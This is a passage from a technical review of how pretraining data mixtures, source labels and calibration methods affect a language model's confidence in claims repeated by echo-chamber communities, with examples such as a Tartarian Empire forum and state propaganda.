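Early developers mostly set weights by judgement, for example by using more of Wikipedia than its size would justify. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, let small models choose instead. They train a reference model on the default mixture, then train a second small model, the proxy, and keep comparing the two models' losses. A domain's excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts its text than the reference model does, with negative values counted as zero. Apart from a small smoothing term, the weights then change according to

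new weight ∝ old weight × e^(excess loss)

If two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1, their weights would move to 57% and 43%. The developer averages the weights over the whole run and trains the full-sized model with the averages. The aim is to keep the largest excess loss in any domain as small as possible.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the Pile with source weights from 280-million-parameter models raised its average accuracy on five tests by 6.5 points. The weights increased general web text from 11% of the mixture to 61%, and cut Wikipedia from 9.2% to 7.0% and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, from 10.7% to 0.5%. These weights are a poor guide to how good a source is. A larger proxy model gave more weight to a different collection of web text, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*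 (2026) shows that the weights can swing widely during a run.

The formula does not take into account whether text is true. Xie and colleagues explain that excess loss can be low when text is very easy to predict or almost random. A forum that repeats one simple story might lose weight because the proxy model learns the story quickly, while a forum with an elaborate but learnable mythology might gain weight. *DomainPilot* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that use the loss on individual texts, since a high loss can mean that a text is new to the model, noisy, difficult or just short.

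In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) treat choosing a mixture as a prediction problem. They trained 512 models with a million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 domains, then fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss from its mixture. The regression can score a million untried mixtures in under ten seconds of computing time. In their main experiments, it predicted loss on general web text, and the resulting weights did as well as DoReMi's or better with a tenth of the computation. Low loss on web text was also more closely correlated with good benchmark scores than low loss on Wikipedia was.

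Current methods often optimise for benchmarks directly. The method behind Olmo 3, described in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), minimises the average number of bits per byte that a model needs to predict the correct answers to 52 sets of problems in mathematics, programming and common-sense reasoning. This target rewards a model for giving correct answers more probability, so a mixture with less of B would score better if the tests included questions about the palaces. But a few bad answers about one community's favourite subject would hardly change an average over 52 general tests.

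The domains are also too broad to separate communities. *Olmo 3* describes sorting web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then optimising the topic weights. A conspiracy site and a museum site on the same topic would get the same weight unless the quality classifier scored them differently.

*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which chooses domain weights that move a model towards the predictions of a target model. This could pass on the target model's errors. If the target model believed in the Tartarian Empire, matching its predictions more closely would mean adopting that belief.

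The regression approach does not require these targets. A developer could define domains by community and minimise the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of questions. Training enough small models would be a problem, because Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the number needed rises in proportion to the number of domains. Their standard setting is 3 × (domains + 1), or about 3,000 models for 1,000 communities. They also found that models with one million parameters gave unreliable rankings of mixtures, so they settled on 30 million. Even a model of that size probably stores too few facts to show how a mixture affects factual confidence.

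### What a label changes

A source label is a web address, domain name or tag that a developer places with a document during training. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal of labels with the example of a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A label gives the model the source directly. Without one, the model has to infer the source, and a few Reddit-like sentences can push it into what the paper calls a "Reddit mode".

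In the two-community example, a question with A's label would get the true answer with a probability of 0.95, even if it contained several of B's phrases. With B's label, the probability would be 0.10. But most users don't label their questions. Without a label, an ideal predictor would go back to inferring the community and answer as if it had never seen a label.

Real models have limited capacity, so labels might also affect what they learn. The best-known evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained models on invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models*. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared at all. Adding the junk cut what models stored about the first group to as little as a twentieth. With a special token at the start of each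 useful biography, models stored half as much as they did without junk. With the token and 300 appearances per person instead of 100, the loss disappeared.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to training text would let a model identify the sources rich in knowledge and learn more from them, without being told which they are. But the junk text in their experiments contained facts that appeared too rarely to be learned, not false facts. When they replaced it with repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, this did not harm the model's learning of the useful knowledge. An echo chamber's text is more like those repeated biographies, or even like the useful ones, because it repeats the same claims many times. A label might therefore mark the Tartaria forum as a good source of facts.

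### From invented biographies to web addresses

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on real web text. Its method, MeCo, puts the site's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without labels. The model is trained to predict the text but not the labels.

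Later studies tried other labels and got mixed results:

| Label | Tokens without labels | Tokens with labels, for about the same benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name, with MeCo | 240 billion | 160 billion |
| Full web address | 100 billion | 60 billion |
| Detailed quality score | 100 billion | 60 billion |
| Detailed topic and format | 100 billion | 80 billion |
| Broad quality score or topic | 100 billion | No saving |

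The figures for full web addresses come from Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, and those for quality scores and topics from Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*. Both groups trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. The saving from web addresses appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples before the question. Without them, the average score was 46.9, against 46.7 for ordinary training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also did not reproduce MeCo's benefit, perhaps because they used different data and tests. In *Beyond URLs*, combining an address with a quality score gave no lasting advantage over either alone.

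Labels have already been used beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model trained with a line before each text that gives its content type, language, domain and source.

### Reliability or sorting?

Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. The model may learn which sources are useful and give them priority, or it may only learn to organise the corpus better, without learning which groups of documents are useful. They found that random strings worked as well as real domain names, as long as each site kept the same string. The labels therefore only need to show which documents come from the same site.

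This fits the sorting explanation but doesn't rule out the other. A model could compare a site's text with the rest of the corpus and learn that the site is accurate, even if its name is meaningless. Models did something similar in the experiments on learned source trust, where random strings identified the sources.

Factual tests should help decide between the explanations, but so far they have provided only weak evidence. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, MeCo raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. Ordinary training on 80 billion more tokens raised it to 37.8, so most of MeCo's gain could come from learning more in general. The researchers also trained each model only once.

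Adding a web address to common-sense questions changed how many the model got right. It answered 60.9% correctly with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan. The model had learned to associate the sites with different kinds of answer. But 4chan's address had only a small effect, perhaps because its users know as much about everyday facts as anyone else. Questions on which the two sites disagree would make the test more informative.

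Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, used questions of that kind. They trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent, then asked questions such as which agency publishes the census. Each question had different right answers in two countries. The researchers counted how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer in both cases when they changed the country in the prompt:

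| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped, but size and the country in the prompt accounted for most of the improvement. A label like this might prevent the errors in the vaccine study, in which models applied American schedules to other countries. For Mukherjee and colleagues' questions, a model only needs to sort the sources by country, because each country's answer is right for that country. But the Tartaria forum and the Park Service can't both be right about the palaces, so a model that sorts them perfectly still has to choose between them when the question has no label.

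There is direct evidence that labels can improve or worsen how well models sort text. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could identify the author of a Guardian article from a model's internal activity after the model had read up to 100 tokens. The classifier did best with models trained with web addresses or detailed topics as labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), by Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, found that labels made sorting worse when prompts were short. The researchers generated text from 32 artificial grammars and labelled half of it with some or all of the choices that defined the grammar. Given five tokens to continue, models trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while models trained with full labels never did. With 25 tokens, the two were about equal, at 82%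 and 83%.

The two results are compatible if a model that has relied on labels needs more text to identify a source without them. In that case, labels might weaken the wording effect in short questions, because the model would be slower to recognise the forum behind "old-world builders". It would also be slower to recognise coin specialists by their jargon. One reason for doubt is that Higuchi and colleagues' models predicted the next token equally well with and without labelled training, even at the fifth position, when they had little text to go on.

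That study is also the only one of these label experiments known to have measured calibration. The expected calibration error fell during training both with and without labels, and the two didn't differ significantly. But the study measured calibration for the next token of an artificial language, where no statement is true or false. We would expect this result from the ideal predictor, and it doesn't show whether labels make a model less sure of a false claim that one community repeats.

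One way of using labels would clearly damage calibration. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi strengthen a label's influence by exaggerating the difference between a model's predictions with and without it:

P(answer) ∝ P(without label) × (P(with label) / P(without label))^γ

They set γ to 1.5 and warn that the results are no longer faithful probabilities. In the two-community example, the model would then give the Tartarian answer to a neutral question with B's label with probability 0.99, although only 90% of B's own documents give it.

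To test labels properly, researchers could train models on the same corpus with real site labels, shuffled labels or no labels. They would then ask each model unlabelled questions on which a reliable community and an unreliable one disagree, and compare its confidence with its accuracy. If real labels only helped a model tell the communities apart, it would be no more likely than the other models to favour the reliable one.

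### Who decides which communities are unreliable?

Developers who want to give unreliable communities less weight need a list of them. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings are convenient, but *Brand-as-Memory* describes them as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. *The SMeL Test* accepts that trustworthiness is subjective and depends on context, but still uses three tiers, with encyclopedias and respected news organisations at the top, forums and blogs in the middle, and fiction and unattributed text at the bottom. Because all forums share a tier, one for coin specialists would be ranked the same as the Tartaria forum.

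A source can also be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Guan notes that Ashkinaze and colleagues consider this a core limitation of giving each source a single rating. Rating sources by subject would be fairer but would require many more judgements, each based on less evidence.

The people who set the weights also gain power over what a model believes. A government that controls a developer could call its critics unreliable and reduce their share of the training text. Labels could be misused too. *Brand-as-Memory* warns that people could exploit how a model responds to a source's identity to launder or suppress content.

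But leaving the weights alone also favours some sources, because sampling in proportion to size gives the most influence to the groups that publish most. DoReMi cut the weight of biomedical papers by 96% without anyone deciding that they were unreliable. Since every corpus has some mixture, the better safeguard is to publish the weights and the reasons for them so that outsiders can object. The Olmo developers publish their mixture, but the developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret.

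Minority views that turn out to be right are harder to handle. The coin columns in the table show the damage when a developer treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of error. Lowering a source's weight does less damage than removing it, because users who know the jargon can still get some of the specialists' knowledge from the model. But a low weight can be close to removal in practice, since a model may learn almost nothing from a source whose share of the training mixture is below a critical level.

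A developer could instead ask whether a community gathers its own information. Specialists who examine coins produce independent reports even if few people agree with them, while Tartarians who reinterpret the same old photographs mostly don't. This criterion would protect some unpopular groups and is closer to how evidence should be weighed, but nobody has a practical way to apply it to millions of websites. It would also fail when a group makes its own observations badly.

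Propaganda is hard to handle with any method that reweights or labels text by website. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from the government and news sites on Waight and colleagues' list, so halving the weight of those sites would reduce the matching text by just 6%. Labels wouldn't help much with the rest, because state text copied to a fiction site would be labelled with that site's name.

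Developers could score the text itself, wherever it appears. They would have to distinguish articles that repeat propaganda from those that quote it to refute it, and reworded versions could go undetected, as they do in deduplication. Scoring text is still probably the better approach for state media, whose phrasing is unusually consistent. Weighting whole sites makes more sense for a forum whose content mostly stays on its own site.

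### Changing confidence after pretraining

It is cheaper to correct a finished model's confidence than to retrain it. A common method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, on questions with known answers:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits a separate correction to the model's original confidence scores on the first 30% of each test dataset, then rewrites the model's answers so that words such as "probably" match the corrected confidence. Calibration improved on the remaining questions. The paper groups questions by dataset, not by community, but the same procedure would work for any group with enough known answers.

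Whether a correction works depends heavily on the choice of groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a single correction would change nothing, because the model's overall accuracy already matches its 80% confidence. Correcting each group separately would make the model's confidence match its accuracy in both.

A single correction for all questions dominated by one community wouldn't be enough, because it could make the model too unsure about coins and still leave it too sure about the empire. The developer would need separate test questions for each community, or at least for reliable and unreliable communities. The system would also have to identify which group each new question belongs to.

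Even a perfect correction changes only the model's confidence. A model that names the Tartarian Empire as the builder of the palaces with 70% confidence might give the same answer with 5% confidence. That would be useful if the system then declined to answer or looked for evidence, but the correction itself would not supply the right answer.

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence more accurately. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after they reason. This improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike the training data, though noticeable errors remained. Neither set grouped its questions by community, so calibration could improve on average without improving on an echo chamber's claims.

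Asking a model to judge its sources when it answers has achieved little so far. In a small experiment reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

These remedies reach different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Volume effect | Copying effect | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
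| Less weight for a community | Reduces it | Reduces it for copies on the community's own sites | Reduces it slightly unless the cut is large |
| Removing a community's sites | Removes that text's influence | Leaves copies on other sites | Leaves what the model learns from copies elsewhere |
| Deduplication | Reduces it only where text is duplicated | Reduces it for copies that the program detects | Doesn't address it directly |
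| Labels in training only | Unknown | Unknown | Might reduce it in short prompts |
| Labels in training and in the question | Could limit it | Could limit copies from other communities | Could override the prompt's wording |
| Recalibration by group | Corrects confidence only | Corrects confidence only | Corrects confidence only, and only if the groups take wording into account |

In theory, a label in the question has the widest reach, because it specifies whose answer the model should give. But somebody has to choose the label, and an operator who attached an encyclopedia's address to every question would get the encyclopedia's mistake about the coin as well as its answer about the palaces.
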